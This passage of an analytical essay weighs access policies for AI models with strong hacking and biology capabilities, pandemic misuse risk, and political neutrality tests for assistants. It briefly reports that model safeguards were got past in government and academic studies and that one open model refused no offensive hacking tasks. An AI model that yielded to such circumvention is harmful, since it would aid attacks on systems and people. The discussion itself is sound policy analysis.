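One response is to let defenders use a new model before attackers can get anything as good. How long this advantage lasts depends largely on open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release and which often have weak safeguards. GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model used in the Firefox experiment, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

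In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. If a developer gives a new model only to defenders, attackers can expect to download something comparable about half a year later. They may get access sooner if they steal the original or bypass its safeguards, so half a year is roughly the longest head start defenders can count on.

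Half a year gives defenders little time. If users take three months to install a fix, that leaves three or four months to find the flaw, check it, report it and write the fix. Glasswing began on April 7, so by Epoch AI's estimate its head start would have run out in October or early November. At that point, maintainers still hadn't patched seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

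The head start could be longer in this case. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its 2025 tests. But it warned that the estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability seen in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A six-month lag also matters more when progress is fast. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model six and a half months ahead can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long.

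Having a better model gives defenders an advantage only if it lets them do something that attackers can't. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that this advantage may disappear once a field approaches a performance ceiling, because nobody can then have a much better model than anyone else. The outcome would then depend on whether the ability itself favours attack or defence. Software could be fairly safe at the ceiling, since a model that finds every flaw could help defenders remove them all. The ceiling may be much less safe for biological threats.

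### Three policies on access

Developers have tried several ways of releasing models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic started by giving access to selected defenders. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview in early April and had found more than 10,000 flaws by the time Project Glasswing expanded in June. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate verification programme to create three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

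OpenAI's trusted-access scheme works on a similar principle. People who can show that they do defensive work get fuller use of its models than the general public. OpenAI has good reason to be careful about who qualifies, because in August it announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards more heavily.

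Under such schemes, the developer can still raise the standards for entry, watch for misuse and remove anyone who abuses the model. But it has to identify defenders in advance, which is hard because a security tester's work looks much like an attacker's until the attacker steals something.

With open release, nobody has to choose who gets access. According to The Decoder, people can run an open model privately, adapt it and save money, and no provider can change it or shut it off. A hospital that doesn't want to send details of its weaknesses to a foreign company might value that privacy a great deal. But AISI, which The Decoder quotes, describes the risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

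Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried a compromise by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the improvement.

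Removing knowledge of attacks from a model is better than nothing, since it might delay attackers by some weeks with little effect on other users. But much of a model's skill at attacks seems to come from being good at programming in general, which Moonshot's customers want. To the extent that the removal works, it also hinders defenders, who need the same knowledge to find flaws in their own systems. And anyone who has the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

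### The small organisations

Glasswing's partners secure some of the world's most important software, but most organisations that attackers could target will never be partners. A dental practice or a town council may run a website that nobody has updated since the person who built it left. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts such organisations with large technology firms that are willing to spend heavily on the best defences.

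The case for wide access is that there are far too many computer systems for a few experts to look after. An attacker with AI can easily examine thousands of them, including ones once too small to be worth the effort. If a dentist's own AI agent could check the practice's computers every night, fix weak settings and install updates as they came out, the practice would have something close to a security team.

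How much the dentist needs the strongest model depends on where the flaw is. If it is in PHP, a single fix by the PHP maintainers protects every website that installs it, so a small group of defenders with early access can search for such flaws on everyone's behalf. The dentist then needs only an agent that installs the fix promptly, which an ordinary model can probably do. But nobody else will look for mistakes in how the practice set up its own network. Zero Energy tested this second kind of weakness, at least partly, because the models had to find a path through one particular network.

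Patching delays are the main argument against giving everybody the strongest model immediately. An attacker can use a new ability the day it is released, while a defender has to wait for maintainers and suppliers to issue fixes. A hospital, for example, may also have to wait for a weekend to restart its computers. Releasing the model to both at once would treat them equally but leave the defender behind for weeks or months.

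A reasonable policy would therefore separate repair from attack as far as possible. From the start, everyone could have an agent that installs updates and checks settings, while the ability to break into unfamiliar systems would reach the public later. Maintainers of widely used software, even small projects, should be among the first to get access, and they also need money and bug reports that someone has verified. The separation won't be perfect, because an agent that can thoroughly test its owner's network could test someone else's. Requiring users to prove that they control a system before the agent tests it would help, at least until an open-weight model could do the same work without that check.

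### Equal empowerment, half a year late

Under staged access, the safeguard is that defenders have better AI than attackers, and for a while better AI than everyone else. This departs from the balance-of-power argument, which relies on people having comparable AI. It is a clear example of Altman's trade of empowerment for resilience.

People left out of Glasswing still benefit from it, because when a partner repairs a browser, everyone who uses that browser is safer. But they get none of the power that AI gives the partners, and they have to trust the people who hold it. For some months, the developer and its partners could break into systems that nobody outside the group could properly defend. Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. A bank is an easy choice, but a government may see an independent researcher who investigates its spyware as an attacker, even if journalists see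 the researcher as a defender.

Staged access leaves a lasting gap between people, though its supporters can argue that the inequality is temporary because each model, or something like it, eventually reaches everyone. By the time the public gets this spring's abilities, the selected group will have this autumn's. If the lag stays at six or seven months, people outside the group will always be that far behind, and their disadvantage in what they can do will grow if progress speeds up.

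Open-weight models keep that gap from widening, because if a developer holds back a model for two years, outsiders will have caught up anyway. This also limits the time defenders have to prepare. A shorter lag would bring people closer to equal power but leave more unpatched systems exposed. The best way to ease this conflict is to make repairs faster. If maintainers and users could patch most flaws within a few weeks, defenders would need only a few weeks' head start.

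## Pathogens and Bostrom's vulnerable world: when one person can harm millions

Most attacks on software do limited damage, and maintainers can fix the flaw afterwards. But a single release of an engineered virus might kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine. Altman answered the question about Dr. Evil by saying that good people far outnumber bad ones, but that is little comfort if one bad person can do so much harm.

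### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would, by default, destroy the civilisation that drew it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back.

Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists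 would have had the same idea. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. Even in the optimistic version, people would have fled the cities and the police would have executed anyone they caught with forbidden materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

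- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Some of his black balls don't involve lone individuals, such as one that gives powerful states a strong reason to strike first. But "easy nukes" is the hardest case for the empowerment reading, because giving everyone more power to pursue their own ends would let a few people stop everyone else from pursuing theirs.

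A weapon that spreads can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make than one that doesn't. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device. But if the same team could make a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

### One in ten million

Suppose N people have a dangerous capability, and each has a small probability p of misusing it. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody misuses it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one misuse is

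1 − (1 − p)^N

| People with the capability | If p is one in ten million | If p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 63% |

If 100 million people have the capability and each has a one in ten million chance of misusing it, ten people would misuse it on average. The good behaviour of everyone else would not reduce that number.

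Modest improvements in human nature wouldn't help much either. If p fell by half, the chance of at least one misuse would still be 99.3%, and getting it below 10% would require reducing p roughly a hundredfold. Using a different argument, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how few people it would take to cause devastation.

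The formula assumes that people succeed or fail independently, but people who rely on the same AI model may all fail for the same reason. If there is a 50% chance that its advice contains a mistake that ruins every attempt, the chance of a successful misuse can't exceed 50%, however many people try. Connections between people can also increase the danger. Bostrom expects that one attack would give others the idea, so more might follow.

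The value of p also depends on both how many people want to do harm and how many of them can. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 100 people in a population of 100 million. If there were 100, ten of them would have to succeed for p to be one in ten million. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that any of them did would be about 1%.

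The value of p also changes, since better AI may raise it and better defences lower it. If the police or laboratory suppliers stopped 99% of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the 99.995% figure would fall to 9.5%.

Other defences reduce the damage from misuse without preventing it. If each infected person infects three others on average, an outbreak grows. If cleaner air, masks and isolation prevent more than two-thirds of those infections, each person infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. The release would still count as a misuse in the formula, but it might kill dozens of people instead of millions.

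### What AI adds to a novice's abilities

The most thorough test of whether AI makes novices more capable took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned each person either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

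Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result doesn't show that AI was useless. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

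*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on a common interpretation of the result, that novices lack the hands-on skill that only practice provides. The original analysis of one of the tasks had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, partly because the AI models often gave bad advice. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, although those 29 people may also have been more able. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

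*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) similarly warns biosecurity professionals against relying on people's inexperience in the laboratory as a safeguard. If the paper is right, a repeat of the trial with current models could find a much larger effect.

AI has already made a larger difference in work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. AI models working alone often did better still, so the participants weren't making full use of them. The critical blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was about 5%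 without AI and 17% with it, which is still low.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the models AISI tested had become better at biology questions but struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

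People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that they may benefit more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the formula, N is much smaller for this group, but p may be higher.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results of the Cambridge trial. The median would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

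Among 100 million people, a 0.3% chance corresponds to a p of about one in 33 billion, more than 3,000 times lower than one in ten million. The forecasters may be badly wrong, and they disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. But few seem to think the world is anywhere near "easy nukes". Even so, a risk of 0.7% a year would add up to almost 7% over a decade, which is a lot for a disaster of that size.

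### How developers limit biological help

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them. This seems wise because a trial takes months, and the models it tests may be out of date by the time the results appear.

The main safeguard is to have the model refuse dangerous requests. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic has strengthened its latest models' restrictions on biological research that could also help make weapons. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty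 getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards.

Developers also watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that these included five cases of researchers doing biological work that could have aided weapons development, and that Anthropic banned accounts in response. None of these cases involved the company's most capable models. The cases fit the idea that trained people are a greater concern than novices, but they also show that misuse is hard to identify, since research that could help a weapons programme may also have a legitimate purpose. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, adds that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law would have stopped the users.

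Some developers ask only how much a new model would add to the existing danger. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3, as a source of help for novices planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result, and Reflection used it as only one piece of evidence. The comparison is sensible, because withholding Beam would achieve little if people could get the same help elsewhere. But if each developer compares its model with the most helpful one already available, each can add a little to the danger without anyone being responsible for the total.

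### Materials, medicines and cleaner air

Zuckerberg would rather control materials than knowledge. In Meta's August essay, he points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. That record suggests few people want to do such things, but it is less reassuring about how many would succeed with much better help. Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda tried to obtain biological weapons.

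Physical goods are probably easier to control than ideas, as Zuckerberg says, and Bostrom partly agrees. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, while the public would be barred from buying machines for making it. This rule would inconvenience very few people. But Gounder reports gaps in how the United States screens DNA orders, so the safeguard Zuckerberg relies on is not yet in place.

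Zuckerberg's other proposal is to develop cures faster and have regulators approve them more quickly. Faster cures would be valuable even if nobody ever made a weapon. But a cure would still take time to design, test and manufacture, and a contagious disease would keep spreading in the meantime.

Altman therefore calls for "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", which work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. Filtering the air in a school removes an unknown virus as well as a familiar one. He says no AI company can provide this protection alone and that it needs a society-wide effort.

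Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for a general programme of speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He called it "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. For biology, he favours measures such as better ventilation, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. His reason is partly political. People can live as they like without a powerful protector when defence is easy, but may have to accept one when attack is easy.

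Cleaning indoor air is the most attractive option for anyone who holds the empowerment reading, because it protects people whatever their ends are, including people who have no AI agent, and nobody has to decide which users to trust. But individuals pursuing their own ends won't buy enough of it. A café owner pays for the filters, while much of the benefit goes to people whom the customers would otherwise have infected later. Public money or building rules would have to make up the difference.

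Defensive technology may also arrive too late or not be good enough. Bostrom had earlier proposed a programme similar to Buterin's, called differential technological development, but he doesn't think it can deal with cases where attack keeps the advantage even once technology is fully mature. In software, finding more flaws eventually helps defenders because they can fix them, but nobody can fix the vulnerabilities of eight billion human bodies overnight.

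### Would the remedies be worse than the threat?

Bostrom thinks a general ability to survive black balls would require preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction. He thinks it would also require global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake.

He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, and AI monitors the wearer's hands and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the AI alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom says almost nothing about the system's drawbacks, which he considers well known, and warns readers not to take his silence to mean that they are minor.

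A system able to catch anyone preparing a weapon could also catch anyone organising a strike or meeting a journalist. The misuse calculation also applies to governments. If 200 countries each had such a system, and each had a 1% chance in a given year of coming under leaders who would turn it against their opponents, the chance of this happening in at least one country that year would be about 87%. A government that could see everything might then be impossible to remove. Constant surveillance might also enlarge the apocalyptic residual by angering people.

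In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether the threat is growing. He has yet to see data supporting the claim, made by many people in technology, that guns, germs and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He also warns that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that a society that plans for very unlikely extremes may end up with poor rules for everything else.

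On current evidence, Bostrom's critics have the stronger argument. The Panopticon would certainly take away everyone's privacy to reduce a risk that the median forecaster puts well below 1% a year, and screening DNA orders could also reduce that risk. If cities were blowing up, hardly anyone would refuse the tags. But some black balls might leave no time to build the system after someone had drawn them. That is a good reason to prepare narrower measures early, such as outbreak monitoring and background checks for certain laboratories, but a much weaker reason to put cameras on eight billion people in advance.

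### Mill's register of poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, never merely for that person's own good. Liberals can accept this harm principle as a limit on empowerment without agreeing on what makes a life go well. Mill extended it to cases of "definite risk of damage". An AI agent that refuses to help its user make a biological weapon is therefore not being paternalistic.

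It is harder to justify restricting the millions of people who would never misuse the help. Mill considered a similar problem with poisons, which people bought for useful purposes as well as for murder. He opposed a ban, and he also opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, since this would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred to have sellers record who bought what, and why. He thought governments were much more likely to abuse a power to prevent crimes than a power to punish them.

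A register of this kind deters poisoners who fear prison and helps the police find the others. It would do much less to stop someone who wanted to kill millions and didn't expect to survive. Developers would have to check who people are and what they are working on before giving them the most dangerous biological help. This goes further than Mill wanted for poisons, but the greater harm seems to justify it.

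Unequal access to AI is also less of a disadvantage with pathogens than in a lawsuit or a negotiation. A tenant with a weak AI agent may lose to a landlord with a strong one, but knowing how to make a dangerous virus wouldn't protect her from someone else's. Vaccines and clean air protect her, and she can have them without that knowledge. The balance-of-power argument therefore gives her little reason to want a virologist's capability.

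The restrictions would still be a serious burden for some people. Zuckerberg imagines "personal biologists" who use superintelligence to design treatments for individuals, and a parent whose child has a very rare disease might badly want to do this. A competent scientist in a country with few recognised institutions might struggle to prove that her work was legitimate. Staged access to hacking tools eventually gives everyone the same abilities, but these restrictions might have to last for as long as attack remained easier than defence.

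A liberal could reasonably accept these restrictions if they covered only the help most useful for making weapons, and if developers published the criteria, applied them equally and let people appeal. The parent's agent could then still explain the disease, read the research and find a laboratory permitted to do the work. Someone would have to decide how large a risk counts as definite, but they would be judging danger to others rather than which lives are worth living.

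Nobody can keep such a register for an open-weight model, because its users don't have to ask anyone's permission. The companies that sell DNA would have to keep the register instead.

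## Can an assistant be neutral among its users' ends?

A developer that refuses to help anyone make a virus can fairly claim to be preventing harm without taking a view on how people should live. But most of what people want from an assistant is harmless. If an assistant served some harmless ends better than others, its developer would be influencing which ways of life do well, and the empowerment reading was supposed to prevent that.

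### A federal rule against ideological AI

The United States government has tried to make neutrality a condition of its AI contracts. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

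The order itself singles out one side. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes its ban on manipulating responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A vendor reading that sentence would know that officials were most likely to look for DEI. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, repeated the sentence in his guidance to agencies that December but left out the reference to DEI.

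Vendors show compliance mostly through documents. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires a vendor to supply at least its rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and its risks, advice for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the standing instructions a developer gives the model, what its filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Vought sets no pass mark and doesn't define "ideological dogma".

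The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have applied it differently. The Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers in May to put both principles into new contracts. The Pentagon issued template contract language on October 20. Harper reports that compliance is mandatory, although each branch can adapt the wording.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has softened its version. Companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly removes that phrase and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts"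 to have their models answer factually, but the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and formal rulemaking will follow.

Because the contract doesn't define neutrality, much depends on how officials will run those tests. The June draft would have let them test models unannounced, using benchmarks they didn't have to disclose beforehand, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Secret tests are harder to game, but vendors have to guess what the government considers neutral. The officials also work for a president with political opponents, and the next president may worry about different dogmas.

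### Aim, effect and treatment

Suppose a town lends its hall to every club for one free evening a week. The chess club doubles in size, while the choir loses half its members because the walls are thin and it has to sing quietly. The town didn't mean to favour chess, so it was neutral in aim. It gave each club the same evening, so it was also neutral in treatment. But its policy helped the chess club more than the choir, so it wasn't neutral in effect.

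Liberal philosophers disagree about which kind of neutrality a government owes its citizens. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), defended neutrality of aim. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) quotes his description of a state that does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine, or overall view of life and morality, over another. He thought neutrality of effect was unworkable because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to keep up than others. Ronald Dworkin similarly argued in his essay "Liberalism" (1978) that political decisions should be independent, as far as possible, of any particular view of what makes a life good. This requirement restricts a government's reasons for a policy but not the policy's effects.

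Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), understood neutrality as helping or hindering the parties equally, which is closer to neutrality of effect. He thought it could be a matter of degree, and he didn't think governments should generally pursue it. Alan Patten's *Equal Recognition* (2014) defends neutrality of treatment, the view that a state should accommodate rival ways of life equally, regardless of its intentions or how each way of life then fares.

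The federal order mainly concerns what developers intend, because it forbids them to encode judgments "intentionally". But an agency can't observe intentions, and the paired prompts that Vought mentions test how a model treats each side. A model could satisfy the order's wording and still fail such a test. If its training data contained far more good writing on one side of a debate, it might argue that side better without anyone having planned it.

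Neutrality of aim is too weak a standard for the empowerment reading, because a user whose assistant serves them badly is helped little by the fact that nobody intended it. Equal treatment seems a better standard, but it may still leave some people's ends much less well served than others'.

### Nagel's objection and the Sunday bakery

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed comparing people's shares of primary goods, which are all-purpose means such as liberties, opportunities and income. A state that distributed these fairly wouldn't have to judge anyone's ends. Thomas Nagel objected in a 1973 review, "Rawls on Justice", that primary goods aren't equally useful for all ends. They are more useful to people who can pursue their plans largely on their own than to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, with particular traditions or economic relations.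 Nagel concluded that Rawls's theory had a strong individualistic bias.

A personal agent could have the same bias. Suppose Maya owns a bakery and wants to expand. Her neighbour Ruth wants the shops in town to close on Sundays again and people to spend the day together. Both use the same agent, and it works equally hard for each. Maya's agent finds a cheaper supplier, applies for a permit and arranges deliveries for Sunday morning. Ruth's agent invites the street to a Sunday lunch, but it can't make people come, and several neighbours decline because their own agents have found them weekend work.

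Maya can reach her goal if a few people agree to trade with her. Ruth needs most of the town to change its habits, and everyone else's agent makes it easier for them to keep those habits. So equal access to equally good agents may leave Ruth with less effective power than she had before anyone had an agent.

The companies' hopes for AI fit Maya's life better than Ruth's. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg calls invention the primary purpose of superintelligence and looks forward to a more entrepreneurial economy with one-person product studios. Altman expects people with powerful AI to "find new ways to generate value". Zuckerberg also expects agents to improve people's relationships and free up their time, which would help Ruth a little, but she wants a day off that everyone takes at once.

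A liberal can answer that agents are good at helping people find each other and organise. Ruth's agent could find 40 households that also want quiet Sundays and help them agree on one street where nobody trades. Organising such a group used to take someone months of evenings. Agents may help with communal ends more than Nagel's objection suggests, at least when enough people share those ends and live near one another.

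Rawls replied that no society can have room for every way of life, and that it is not an injustice when one dies out under fair conditions. So Ruth has no claim on how her neighbours spend their Sundays. This seems correct, but it means giving up on neutrality of effect. It also assumes that conditions are fair. The shops may have stayed closed partly because their owners were tired by Saturday night, and agents would remove that limit without anyone having voted on it.

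Ruth can reasonably ask for a vote. A town can decide together whether shops open on Sundays, as many have. She could campaign for a closing law while Maya campaigned against it, and it would then matter a great deal whether the assistant argued equally well for both.

### How developers measure even-handedness

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while one charged version takes it for granted that the country is being invaded. A language model then grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

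- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107 respectively, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and slightly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. They did worse on strongly charged liberal questions than on strongly charged conservative ones.

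OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because people seldom ask about politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. OpenAI also used its own model as the grader, with GPT-5 grading the answers of GPT-5 models.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a different test, which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request made from opposing sides. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for one defending the Republicans'. The grader compares the two responses and scores the pair badly if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points.

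This tests neutrality of treatment fairly directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The first four are too close to rank. The comparison may have been slightly unfair to GPT-5, because Anthropic tested its own models with their standard instructions, which ask for even-handedness, and tested GPT-5 without any.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so Anthropic checked its judgments against other models'. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. The models also disagreed about what counts as equal help. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response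 sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Newer models score higher on even-handedness. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without any standing instructions, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the prompts, while Mythos 5 refused 5.1%. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came on requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of one.

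Users may judge a model's neutrality differently. Harrison (2025) reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought that popular models leaned left on contentious topics, though instructions could make many models more neutral, and more users trusted them as a result. A model can put equal effort into paired requests and still slant its answers to everyone's ordinary questions, which Anthropic's test would largely miss.

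Both companies concentrated on American politics, and neither tested whether a model serves different ways of life equally well. A developer could test that with paired requests too, one for help expanding a village bakery and one for help keeping village life as it is. But if Maya and Ruth received equally thoughtful plans, the model would get a perfect score even if only Maya's plan could work.

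### Impossible, but open to approximation

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI can be politically neutral, partly because the ideal of neutrality already favours some values, such as tolerance, over others. They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderation is a political position, and that doing nothing tends to favour whoever is stronger. Neutrality is hard to verify too, because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions or predict all the consequences of a decision. And AI models learn from text and human ratings that are already biased.

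These arguments apply to different kinds of neutrality. Neutrality of effect is hard to achieve because inaction helps the stronger side, and neutrality of aim is hard to check because intentions can be hidden. The lack of a midpoint is a problem for an assistant that gives its own political opinions. It matters less for one that helps Maya and Ruth write opposing letters, because the assistant doesn't have to take a position between theirs.

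The point about tolerance is harder to avoid, because an assistant that helps both women treats each side of their disagreement as permissible to pursue. Somebody who thinks Sunday trading is a sin would reject that. Neutrality among users' ends therefore rests on a liberal commitment that not everyone shares. Fisher and colleagues accept that a more limited neutrality may be possible for people who do share it. The empowerment reading probably needs only this limited kind, since it is itself a liberal view.

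They recommend approximating neutrality and describe eight ways to do it. The table lists these with a drawback of each.

| Approach | What happens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | It gives a related fact instead of an answer | The fact may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
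| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | A labelled bias can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same answer | The answer can't fit the person |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets answers that match their own slant | People see fewer opposing views |
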